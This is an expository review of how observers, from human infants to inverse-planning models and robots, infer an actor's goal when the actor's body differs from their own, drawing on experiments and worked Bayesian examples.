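# Inferring what a person is trying to achieve when the observer has a different body

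## What changes when the observer has a different body?

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. A man who sees his neighbour pat her coat pockets at her front door understands that she wants her keys. Psychologists, cognitive scientists and roboticists study how an *observer* infers an *actor*'s goal from the actor's behaviour. Most of their theories assume that the actor did something sensible, given what the actor wanted.

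Whether an action is sensible depends on the actor's body. Opening a door with an elbow is odd for someone with two free hands but reasonable for someone with a broken wrist. *Embodiment* means the features of an agent's body that affect how it can act, including its limbs, strength, reach, speed and senses. An *embodiment gap* is any difference between the actor's embodiment and the observer's that changes which actions are possible or how much time or effort they take. The gap is small between two healthy adults and large between a person and a wheeled robot with a two-fingered gripper. Large gaps now matter in practice because engineers train robots on first-person video of human hands, and office workers pass tasks to software agents that have no hands. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys the work on training robots from such video.

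People can see goals in things with bodies unlike their own. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews experiments, begun by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, in which viewers watch geometric shapes move about a screen. When one triangle trembles next to another, viewers tend to report a fight. The review explains such readings by a principle of rational action, which holds that viewers take behaviour as aimed at a goal and assume that the agent pursues it as efficiently as its surroundings allow. Because a cartoon triangle has no goal of its own, these experiments tell us much more about how readily people attribute goals than about how often they attribute the right one.

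### Movement, result and reason

Suppose a woman pours water from a bottle into a glass. An observer might recover the movement (her forearm rises and her wrist turns) or the result (the glass now holds water). She also has a reason for wanting a full glass. She may be thirsty, or she may have noticed a dry plant on the windowsill. *DIRIGENt* (2025), a paper on robot imitation, uses nearly the same scene to illustrate that when an imitator copies the goal, it may not matter whether the bottle was to the left or the right of the cup.

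In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, the psychologists Carpenter and Call distinguish the actions, results and goals that an observer can take from a demonstration, and add the context in which the demonstrator acted. Experiments show that observers do take these separately. In one that they describe, an adult used a rake to pull in an out-of-reach reward. One group of observers saw the adult first flip the rake onto its edge, and another saw no flip. Two-year-old children copied the version they had seen, even when it made them less efficient. Chimpanzees flipped the rake equally often, and were equally good at getting the food, whether or not they had watched anyone flip it. Eighteen-month-old infants can also infer an intended result without seeing it. After watching an adult tug at the ends of a dumbbell and slip off, infants pulled it apart as often as those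 who had watched the adult succeed.

Robots show the same split between copying a movement and achieving its goal. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a robot a video of a person passing a pen from the right hand to the left and putting it in a holder. Although the table in front of the robot was empty, its grippers still closed, met and opened in the right order. Yet after a video of someone sweeping a plastic block into a dustpan with a brush, the same system swept a wooden block into a cardboard box with a banana. In another trial, a version with extra training to follow the demonstrated trajectory matched the demonstrator's wrist rotation more closely but failed to toss a cloth, while a version without that training followed the motion only in part but did toss it. These are single illustrative runs, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs, but they make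 it hard to treat a good copy of a movement as evidence that a machine has recovered a goal.

People very often want one result because it leads to another. The woman wants water in the glass so that she can get it to the plant, and she wants the plant watered so that it lives. Any of these results could be called her "goal", and a helper needs to identify the right one. A robot that correctly infers that she wants a full glass might fetch her a second glass, when a watering can would have been more useful.

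### The correspondence problem

When bodies differ, an observer can't rely on copying the movement, even though that seems the most direct way to learn from a demonstration because it requires no guess about what anyone wants. This difficulty is called the correspondence problem. *The Correspondence Problem* (Dautenhahn and Nehaniv, 2002) starts with the easy case of two animals of the same species, age and sex, where left arm maps to left arm and tail to tail. *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* (Nehaniv and Dautenhahn) points out that even this case involves a choice. If two people face each other and one raises her left arm, the other can fairly copy her by raising the left arm too or by raising the right to make a mirror image.

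When two arms have different numbers of joints, there is no simple one-to-one mapping between their movements. Dolphins that imitate people wiggle their pectoral fins when a person waves bent forearms, and use their tail when the person uses both legs. Either the dolphin or the experimenter had to decide that the tail would correspond to two legs.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give the problem a mathematical form. Write *x* for a state of one agent (the condition of its body and surroundings) and *y* for a state of the other. Write *s* for a sequence of actions by the one and *t* for a sequence by the other. A correspondence consists of a set Φ of state pairs that count as matching and a set Ψ of action-sequence pairs that count as matching, subject to one condition:

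if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (x·s, y·t) ∈ Φ

Here x·s is the state the agent reaches by carrying out s from x. Matching actions taken from matching states must lead to matching states. The definition pairs whole sequences of actions because a robot may need several actions to do what a human does in one, such as turning a key.

Many correspondences satisfy the condition, so the imitator also needs a way to rank its attempts. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cut the demonstration into k steps and add up an error over them:

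total error = Σ d((yᵢ, tᵢ), (xᵢ, sᵢ)), for i = 1 to k

The choice of d determines what kind of copying takes place. If d depends only on actions, only the movement matters. If it depends only on states, the states along the way matter, or just the end state when k = 1. The demonstration doesn't set d or k, so the observer has to supply them.

Nehaniv, Dautenhahn and Aris Alissandrakis treated chess pieces as agents with different bodies and had a knight or a bishop imitate a queen's three-move zigzag. Neither can reproduce the moves exactly, and how well each one does depends on whether the score measures the whole path or only the final square. A bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one, so if the queen stops on black, the bishop can only finish nearby.

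*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for a robot to learn tabletop tasks, such as lifting a plate into a dishrack, from a video of a person doing them. One method converted the person's hand pose in every frame into joint angles for a robot hand and played them back. It failed on most of the seven tasks. Another method let the robot practise in simulation, with a reward for moving the object along the path it had taken in the video. This method outperformed playback by 67% over ten trials per task. Differences between the hands explain only part of that margin, because playback also suffered from errors in reading the hand pose from video and could not react when something slipped. The effect of the different hand is clearest in the plate task. The person lifted the plate with the little and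 ring fingers before taking a proper grip, while the robot's much larger hand tilted it up with the ring finger and then gripped it between the middle and index fingers.

Kallakuri (2026) writes in *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* that copying the hand "has no ground truth once the body changes". In simulations with two robot arms, copying the hand's path kept the object within 50 millimetres and 15 degrees of its demonstrated course for a median of 18.7% of the scored frames. Aiming for the object's demonstrated course instead raised the median to 100%. The test favours this object-based method, which aims for the same course that the test scores. Even so, the method passed only a third of the time, because a pass also requires the arm to avoid collisions.

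The steps of a demonstration can matter as well as its final result. When Lum and colleagues rewarded their simulated robot only for the plate's final position (the case k = 1), it got stuck. A plate that lies flat is too wide for the hand to grasp, and the person had solved this by tilting it against a wall, a step that appears in the plate's full path but not in its final position. A single snapshot of the person's hand just before contact also helped, by giving the robot a place to start practising.

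### States, actions, dynamics, reward and policy

The theories in this field share a small vocabulary, which Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, set out for robots and which serves equally well for people. A *state* x is the full condition of the world at a moment, the agent's body included: where the bottle is, how full the glass is, where the hand is. An *action* a is something that the agent can do in that state. The *dynamics* T is the rule that says what happens next:

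xₜ₊₁ ~ T(xₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and is used here because the same action can have different results on different occasions. T depends partly on physics, which is the same for everyone, and partly on the body, since what happens after "push" depends on who is pushing.

A *reward function* R assigns a number to states or actions according to how much the agent wants them. A *policy* π gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each situation. A good policy leads to a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less. Real agents rarely know the full state, so they must choose actions using only their *observations*, which are what they see through their eyes or cameras.

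A goal is the simplest kind of reward function. It gives 1 in every state where the goal holds and 0 everywhere else, so "the glass is full" gives 1 for a full glass and 0 for a half-full one. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) takes its title from a similar idea. Richer reward functions can express trade-offs, such as rewarding a full glass but subtracting for each spilled drop and for effort.

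Goal inference works backwards from the states and actions the observer sees to R. Because the actor's behaviour came from R and T together, the observer must assume some T to recover R. The observer needs the actor's T for this, and its own dynamics become relevant only later, if it decides to act. A robot with a body nothing like a person's could still infer the person's goal correctly if it reasoned with an accurate model of the human body. The embodiment gap causes a wrong inference when the observer models the actor as having the observer's own body, or some other wrong one.

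### Four kinds of embodiment gap

*ImMimic* (2025) separates a visual gap, which exists because a robot arm does not look like a human one, from an action gap, which comes from differences in joint limits, dynamics, size and ways of doing the task. In its measurements, simple grippers generally had a smaller action gap from the human demonstrator than many-fingered robot hands did, so looking human is a poor guide to the size of the action gap. For goal inference, the action gap can be divided further by which part of the observer's model is wrong.

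**Which actions are possible.** A man in a wheelchair enters a library by a 40-metre ramp that runs past a notice board. The stairs beside it are 10 metres long, but he can't use them. Suppose getting inside is worth 100 to him and each metre he travels subtracts 1, so the ramp has a net value of 60. A four-legged delivery robot that can climb stairs is watching. If it assumes that he can climb them too, it calculates that the stairs would have given him 90, and that something along the ramp must have been worth at least 30 to him. It therefore infers that he was interested in the notice board. Bayesian models of goal inference make this kind of comparison with probabilities. The robot calculates correctly, but it wrongly includes the stairs in the man's *choice set*, the courses of action that were really open to him.

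Robots differ from one another in the same way. In Kallakuri's simulations, an industrial arm with a reach of 0.72 metres passed 11 of 17 attempts at human demonstrations, and a small arm with a reach of 0.30 metres passed 2 of 19. The arms did not attempt the same set of demonstrations, so their pass rates are only roughly comparable.

A software agent has no limbs, but for goal inference its body is the set of actions it can take and the effort each one requires. If that effort differs from a person's, the agent can misread her goal. Suppose an office worker has a list of 2,000 customer addresses to check. She opens the first twenty, corrects them by hand and stops because she is tired of clicking. A software agent watching her screen could write a short script and check all 2,000 with little more effort than twenty. If it assumes that the work is as easy for her, it will wrongly infer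 that only those twenty customers matter. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents followed largely the same steps as human workers but relied on programming tools where people used a variety of programs with windows and buttons.

The same action can have different effects when different bodies perform it. A woman can open a door that sticks by leaning her shoulder into it, because her weight and the grip of her shoes hold her in place. A light robot on wheels that pushed the same way would roll backwards. If the robot used its own dynamics to predict her movement, it would expect her to roll away from the door and might infer that she wants to get away from it. Mismatched dynamics can also cause problems when a robot simply copies a person's movements. *X-Sim* (2025) tested a method that replays a person's hand path relative to nearby objects. The method worked well in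 kitchen tasks, where the person and the robot moved in similar ways, but broke down in tabletop tasks, where the robot could not make some of the movements or they had different effects.

An observer can misread a person's goal when one of them perceives something the other does not. Suppose a man takes a nearly full carton of milk from the fridge, sniffs it and pours it down the sink. A household robot with cameras but no sense of smell assumes the milk is good and infers that he wants an empty carton or space on the shelf. The robot may also perceive something the man does not. If its camera picks out the keys behind the fruit bowl while he goes on searching the hall, a robot that assumes he sees what it sees will conclude that he is not looking for keys. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn imagine a bird that learns to imitate a dog whistle. A person without special equipment cannot hear the imitation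 and so cannot judge whether it is good.

Differences in effect and perception still fit the definition of an embodiment gap, because they change what an agent can accomplish and how easily. For example, an agent whose push moves only itself can't open a door by pushing. In practice, the four kinds of difference occur together. Mehta and colleagues, writing about transfer from one robot to another, describe the general situation as one where the objective can stay the same while the body, senses, dynamics and means all change.

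### From human observers to machines

Theories of human goal inference are hard to test because the actors people watch in daily life are mostly other people, whose bodies are similar to their own. One observer might expect actors to be efficient given the actors' own bodies, while another might expect actors to do what the observer would do. Both observers make the same predictions when their bodies match the actor's. Their predictions can differ only when the actor has a different body or is under an unusual constraint. This leaves open whether cognitive scientists' models describe how people infer the goals of actors with different bodies, or only those of actors with similar ones.

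The other question is whether findings about human observers apply to machines. People have spent their lives in a human body and have long practice at watching others. A robot or software agent has only the model of the human body that its designers wrote or its training data contained. Even if people succeed under certain conditions, such as knowing what the actor can and cannot do, a machine may not meet those conditions, and meeting them may not be enough for it to succeed.

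## How do computational models infer a goal from actions?

One of the main computational accounts of human goal inference is *inverse planning*, which works backward from a person's actions to the goal that would have led a planner to choose them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) set out the method, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested a fuller version on adults. Both papers open with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly turns and runs back the other way. She may have remembered something she left behind, changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand. Her movements fit all of these explanations, so to choose between them, inverse planning also uses a model of how people choose actions and an estimate of how likely each goal was to begin with.

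### From a goal to likely actions

A dot is at position x in a maze, and its goal is to reach the letter A. The planner lists the actions available to the dot, gives each one a cost C(a), and uses the dynamics to predict where each would lead. In the 2009 version, the dot could stay still or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that no wall blocked. A step up, down or sideways cost 1, and a diagonal step cost √2, in proportion to its length. Staying still also cost 1, so the planner favoured keeping the dot moving. The costs stopped once the dot reached its goal.

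The planner then computes a value V(x) for each position, which is minus the total cost the dot can expect to pay on its way from there to the goal. The value of taking action a at x is

Q(x, a) = E[V(x′)] − C(a)

where x′ is the next position and E[ ] means the average over the positions that might come next.

A perfect planner would always pick the action with the highest Q. Real people hesitate and take odd turns, so Baker and colleagues used a softer rule, *Boltzmann rationality*:

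P(a | x, goal) = exp(β Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, a′))

The sum covers every action a′ available at x. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. Suppose two routes lead to the same place, one with a cost of 3 and the other with a cost of 4. With β = 0, the agent ignores cost and takes each route half the time. With β = 1, it takes the lower-cost route 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time. Only the difference in cost matters, so routes with costs of 103 and 104 would give the same percentages. The rule treats departures from the best route as random, although people also depart from it in systematic ways.

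### From actions to likely goals

The planner supplies P(actions | goal), the probability that someone with a given goal would do what the observer saw. For a path of several steps, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

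Inverse planning needs a prior because endless goals could explain any path. Someone who walks home by way of the post office may have had a letter to send, or may have wanted to step on those exact paving stones in that order. The paving-stone goal predicts the path perfectly, but a similar goal could be made up for any path. Inverse planning therefore gives complicated goals a low prior, so it favors them only when enough evidence for them builds up.

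In 2005, Baker and colleagues tested whether people weigh evidence this way. They showed sixteen adults overhead animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall, and told them that the mouse had learned a more or less direct route. In one condition, all four runs were more or less direct. In the other, the mouse kept running to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning towards the cheese. After each run, participants saw two possible paths from a new starting place and rated which one the mouse would take.

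The first run was identical in both conditions, and people at first favoured the direct path. Those who then saw detours became more confident with each run that the mouse would go through the middle. Bayes' rule predicts this gradual shift. For example, if the odds start at 20 to 1 against a deliberate stop, and each detour is five times likelier when the mouse means to stop there, two detours make the stop slightly more likely than not. The model's predictions followed the participants' average ratings, but this was an easy test because there were just eight averages to match and the researchers had fitted a scaling curve to those same averages.

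### How well the models match adult observers

The 2009 paper reports three larger experiments. Baker and colleagues told participants they were watching intelligent aliens, shown as small circles moving on a grid 17 squares wide. In the first experiment, three letters marked the possible goals and a wall extended up from the bottom edge. In each of 99 displays, the animation paused partway along the alien's path, and sixteen people rated how likely each letter was to be its goal.

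In some displays the wall had a gap. When an alien went around a solid wall, participants gave similar ratings to goal A in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, because the way around was close to the shortest path to both. When an alien made the same movement around a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, because an alien heading for B could have cut through the gap. Participants were judging the movement against what the alien could have done instead.

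The researchers compared people's ratings with four models, each with a different definition of a goal. In the first, the alien had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way, and in the third, it could visit a subgoal before its final goal. The fourth represented a simple rule of thumb, that the alien probably wants whichever letter it has most recently moved towards. The researchers built this model as an extreme case of the second, in which the goal could change arbitrarily after every step, so only the latest step counted as evidence.

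In the second experiment, 16 people watched longer stretches of an alien's path and judged what it had wanted at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
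|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent heading | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment. Most displays could not distinguish the two, because both make similar predictions when an alien heads straight for a letter. Their predictions differed in displays where the alien had passed the wall and its latest steps pointed equally towards A and B. If it had gone around a wall with a gap, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb, which does not take the earlier detour into account, rated the two about equally.

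No single model of goals best matched participants' judgments in all three experiments. The changing-goal model treated a detour as a change of mind, so it predicted more changes of mind on the next trip. The subgoal model predicted that the alien would visit the same place again, as did participants in the third experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. In each experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' paths also best matched participants' judgments.

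The best value of β changed as well, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The researchers could choose these values only after seeing people's answers, although they checked their models on data held out from the fitting. A machine inferring a new person's goal would need a value of β in advance.

These correlations measure agreement with human judgements, so a model that reproduced people's mistakes would still score highly. The experiments also removed most of the difficulty that a different body creates. The researchers told participants that aliens could pass through gaps but not walls, and gave the models the alien's costs and dynamics outright. They assumed people would take for granted that longer paths cost more and that steps go where the alien intends, and called for experiments to check this.

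Later models apply the approach beyond mazes. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people watched virtual predators and inferred how much each one valued different features of its environment. An inverse planner with a model of the environment explained their inferences. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, such models can infer beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence, among other things, much as people do.

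### Inferring costs as well as rewards

If a girl climbs over a wall to get a cookie, she may love cookies or she may find walls easy to climb. An observer who already knows how hard the climb is for her can tell how much she must want the cookie. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, point out that earlier accounts assumed the observer had this knowledge. Those accounts based the difficulty of an action only on the environment, such as the height of the wall, although the same wall is harder for some people than for others.

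Their alternative is the *naive utility calculus*. It is "naive" in the sense that it describes what ordinary people assume about choices, whether or not choices really work that way. The observer assumes that an agent weighs the reward of an outcome against the cost of getting it:

utility = R(outcome) − C(actions)

The observer then treats both terms as unknown. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, write the inference as

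P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

The likelihood again comes from a Boltzmann rule, this time over whole plans, with a noise parameter κ that equals 1/β.

This has some consequences that match common sense. An observer can be fairly sure that someone values a thing if they make a great effort to get it, but learns little when they pick up something within easy reach, because even a small reward would have been enough. Someone who turns down a task probably did not care much about the result if the task was easy, but may have cared a good deal if it was hard.

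An observer can separate reward from cost by watching several choices between which the costs change. A single choice isn't enough, because high reward with high cost predicts the same action as low reward with low cost. In one of the 2014 experiments, a puppet called Ernie chose a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on a short box. When the banana was on a tall box that he found tiring to climb, he chose the watermelon. He had picked each fruit once, but 12 of 16 five- and six-year-olds said he liked the banana more. (The fruit and the order varied between children.) In a control version, the fruits sat on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to reach, and the children's answers split almost evenly.

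In another experiment, children had to infer what a body could do. An experimenter told them that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of the two could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box. When the cookie was moved to the tall box, both took the cracker. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster, although neither puppet had tried. Cookie Monster had stayed down despite having a reason to climb, while Grover liked the cracker just as much as the cookie. When Grover was the puppet with the strong preference instead, 13 of 16 children chose him.

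The children could also set up their own test. When given a puppet with a known favourite and an unknown ability to climb, 14 of 16 put the favourite on the tall box, where the puppet's choice would be most informative. In all of these studies, the experimenter told the children either what the puppets wanted or how hard the climb was, so they had only one unknown to infer at a time. Adults can infer both at once to some extent. In a conference paper also called *The naïve utility calculus*, a model that inferred costs and rewards together fitted people's judgements about moving agents better than simple goal-inference models did. Infants are also somewhat sensitive to the cost of an action.

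Observers who can infer someone's costs may not always do so. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly assume that others' costs are like their own, and so take a refusal to help as unkindness when helping would have been hard. They also leave open whether children start out assuming that everyone has the same costs and only later learn that costs differ.

### Where the body enters

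An inverse planner contains no explicit model of arms or legs. What it knows about the actor's body is in the choice set, the costs and the dynamics, and all three affect how it scores a path:

P(path | goal) = Π Σ T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, a) × P(a | xₜ, goal)

Here T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, a) is the probability that taking action a at xₜ leads to xₜ₊₁. The product Π runs over the steps of the path. The sum Σ runs over the actions available at each step, because the observer sees where the actor ended up and must consider every action that could have led there.

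The choice set determines which actions are in that sum and which alternatives the Boltzmann rule compares with the actor's action. In the alien experiment, going around the wall counted against goal B only because the alien could have used the gap. If the alien had been too wide to fit, an observer could have inferred nothing about its goal from its not using the gap.

How difficult or unpleasant an action is for the actor affects the inferred goal through Q. This can change the inference even when the actor could have done everything the observer imagines. For example, a man with a bad knee can climb stairs, but he will take a long detour to avoid them.

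The dynamics matter because an actor's body may not do what the actor intended. Suppose a lift has only two buttons, for the third and fourth floors, and a woman with a hand tremor hits the wrong one three times in ten. The light for the fourth floor comes on. An observer that assumes her finger lands where she aims will be certain that she wants the fourth floor. If the two floors were equally likely beforehand, an observer with the right dynamics will leave a 30% chance that she wants the third.

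In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), an inverse planner that reduces a scene to simple facts and leaves out physical dynamics identifies goals less accurately than a planner that includes them. The planner without physics does well when agents head for different objects, but does poorly when the answer depends on whether an agent can push an object to its destination.

Models can account for an actor's senses by representing its beliefs. The 2009 models did not need to represent beliefs because they assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, but newer models do include them. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes inverse planners that infer an agent's goal and belief together, using a function that specifies what the agent can observe in each state. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses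 the Boltzmann rule for agents that plan from their beliefs. With such a model, the household robot that watched a man pour away his milk could consider whether he believed it was sour, but only if the model included people's ability to smell sour milk.

Baker and colleagues note that their mathematics fits two accounts of how observers know about another person's body. People may have a general theory of how agents behave, into which they can put different abilities and costs. Or they may run their own planning process in reverse, asking what they would have wanted if they had acted that way. If they do this without adjusting for the other person's body, they will carry over their own choice set, costs and dynamics. The researchers proposed to test whether observers rely on their own planning by measuring how they plan their own actions and checking whether the same plans predict how they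 interpret others.

### The ramp, the library and the café

The delivery robot that watched a wheelchair user on a library ramp went wrong by including the stairs in his choice set. The Boltzmann rule shows how large such a mistake can be. Suppose that there is a café beside the ramp instead of a notice board. Someone going to the café can also take the stairs, but has to double back at the top. The costs are now:

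| Destination | By stairs | By ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 | 5 |
| Café | 6 | 3 |

The robot sees the man start up the ramp and loses sight of him. It considers the library and the café equally likely beforehand, uses β = 1, and assumes that he can climb stairs. Since each route has a total cost, the value Q of a route is minus that cost. For each destination, the Boltzmann rule gives the probability that he would take the ramp:

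P(ramp | library) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.05

P(ramp | café) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.95

With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

P(library | ramp) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05

The robot is 95% sure that he wants the café. If he could have taken the stairs, this would be a sensible conclusion.

But the ramp is the man's only way to either place. The Boltzmann rule then has one option to consider and gives it a probability of 1, whatever it costs:

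P(library | ramp) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

His choice of route carries no information about where he is going, and the right answer is the one the robot started with.

A wrong cost can distort the inference almost as much. Suppose the man can walk, but a bad knee adds 5 to the cost of the stairs for either destination. The correct probability of the library is then about 0.47, but an observer that ignores the knee still gets 0.05. As the extra cost grows, the correct probability approaches 0.5, so an impossible action has the same effect as one with unlimited cost.

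If the robot treats people as less reliable, its estimate for the library moves closer to 0.5, but the robot also becomes less sensitive to everyone's choices, including those of people who could have used the stairs. With β = 0.2, the robot gives the ramp a probability of 0.35 if he wants the library and 0.65 if he wants the café, so its estimate for the library rises to about 0.35.

A low β also delays the error without preventing it. Suppose the robot sees the man take the ramp on three days and assumes he has the same destination each time. At β = 1, each sighting divides the odds on the library by about 20, so three sightings take them from even to about 1 in 8,000. At β = 0.2, the robot needs fifteen sightings to reach the same odds. The correct odds stay even however often he takes the ramp.

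A better remedy, suggested by the naive utility calculus, is to treat the man's abilities as unknown too. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that he can't use stairs, and β stays at 1. After one sighting, it gives the library a probability of about 0.13. After three, it still gives about 0.10, whereas the robot that was certain he could climb gave about 1 in 8,000. If he takes the ramp a hundred times in a row, the probability rises back to about 0.48. A man who could climb would have taken the stairs now and then, even on his way to the café, so a hundred trips by ramp are good evidence that he can't. The robot can learn this from repeated sightings, which misled the first robot, only because it started with some probability that he couldn't climb.

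## What do infants assume about bodies unlike their own?

Almost everyone an infant watches can do things that the infant can't. Three-month-olds can't yet pick up a ball, and most ten-month-olds can't stand unsupported, let alone jump over a wall. If goal inference depended on having the actor's abilities, infants would make little sense of most of the actions around them. Studying infants is therefore a useful way to test whether an observer needs a body like the actor's, although infants can't tell researchers what they think an actor wants.

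### What looking time measures

Researchers measure *looking time*. In a typical experiment, an infant sits on a parent's lap and watches one kind of event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, or *habituates*. Researchers commonly stop when looking time over three consecutive trials has fallen to half of what it was over the first three. The infant then sees two test events in turn. A coder who can't see the screen times how long the infant looks at each one, stopping when the infant looks away for two seconds.

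If infants look longer at one of two test events, they must have noticed a difference between them. Researchers usually also conclude that the infants found that event less expected. This conclusion needs a good control condition, because infants may look longer at something just because it is brighter, noisier or more fun to watch. Equal looking is even harder to interpret, because the infants may have had no expectation, thought both events likely, or stopped paying attention.

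Southgate, Begus and colleagues (2014), in *Goal representation in the infant brain*, warn that relying on this one measure may give an inaccurate picture of how infants understand goals. They measured brain activity instead. Nine-month-olds wore headgear that uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain while they watched a red cone go around a barrier to collect either a blue cube or a green cylinder. After the cone had gone to the same object twice, an area on the left side of the brain responded more if the cone switched objects than if it repeated its choice. The researchers varied the cone's path so that a change of route could not explain the difference. A similar area responds to new goals in adults. The result suggests that infants register the goal of an actor with no limbs, but the final sample had only 18 infants. The researchers excluded another 22, mostly because they became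 fussy before they had seen enough trials.

### Learning from one's own reaches

Much of this field builds on an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reviews it and later work. Six- and nine-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They seemed to see the toy as the goal of the reach.

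One explanation is that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it. They start to reach for things between three and five months of age, and experiments like Woodward's give mixed results with infants younger than about five months. To test this, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that stuck to Velcro-covered toys when the infants swiped at them. The infants then watched an actor wearing the same kind of mitten. They looked longer when the actor reached for a new toy, but untrained infants did not. In related work, infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens did not show the effect either.

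Older infants show a similar link between what they can do and what they understand. In one experiment, infants of six, eight and ten months watched a hand move towards a large or a small ball. All three groups looked ahead to the target when the hand was open for a whole-hand grasp, which they could all make. A pinching grip, which usually develops at around eight months, helped only the two older groups look ahead. In another experiment, ten-month-olds who had practised pulling in a toy with a cane later understood what another person was using a cane for, but those who had only watched the practice did not.

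Age alone can't settle the question, because older infants have also watched more actions and have more mature brains. The training experiments are better evidence, but Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, find the results puzzling. Mitten training helps infants only when the actor wears the same mittens and touches the same toys, which would be odd if the infants had learned something general about other people's intentions. Yet trained infants also expect an actor to stop reaching over a barrier once it is gone, although their training involved no barriers, so they must already have known something about reaching. Liu, Brooks and Spelke suggest that infants learn something simpler from the mittens, namely that touching a toy makes it move.

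The training may also be less effective than researchers once thought. van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, critically reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first one, in which Needham and colleagues had three-month-olds play with the mittens over two weeks. van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, then tested the two-week programme in Sweden and found that it did not increase infants' reaching and grasping. This study concerned infants' own movements, so it does not directly contradict what Sommerville found, after a few minutes of training, about how infants see other people's reaches. But it does make it less certain that the mittens give infants much useful practice.

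### An efficiency principle for any agent

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants can understand actions they have never performed. On their account, set out in Csibra's *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), infants relate an action to its result and to the physical obstacles around it. They expect the action to be efficient, as adults do when they see goals in moving triangles. This *efficiency principle* does not depend on the actor having arms or legs, so it can apply to a person, a ball or a mechanical claw.

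Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) tested the idea with animated circles in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. In one test event the small circle made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight across. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Other infants had watched the circle make the same jump when the barrier was not in its way. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, so the jump was not simply more interesting to watch.

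According to *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), nine-month-olds interpret animated shapes in the same way. One-year-olds can also use the principle to work out what they can't see. If a shape jumps on its way to a goal and a screen hides the ground beneath it, they infer a barrier behind the screen.

A later version of the experiment made the two test events more alike. After infants had watched an agent jump over a tall barrier, the researchers replaced the barrier with a lower one. The agent then jumped either as high as before or just high enough to clear it. In a laboratory, 20 six-month-olds looked longer at the needlessly high jump. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues repeated the test by video call with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months and found similar results (*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, 2021).

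Results with animated shapes might not extend to human bodies, because infants could have different expectations for each. *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions* (Southgate, Johnson and Csibra, 2008) therefore used human actions that no real body could perform. Infants still attributed goals to these actions, as long as they were efficient. They could not have learned to do this by making such movements or seeing others make them.

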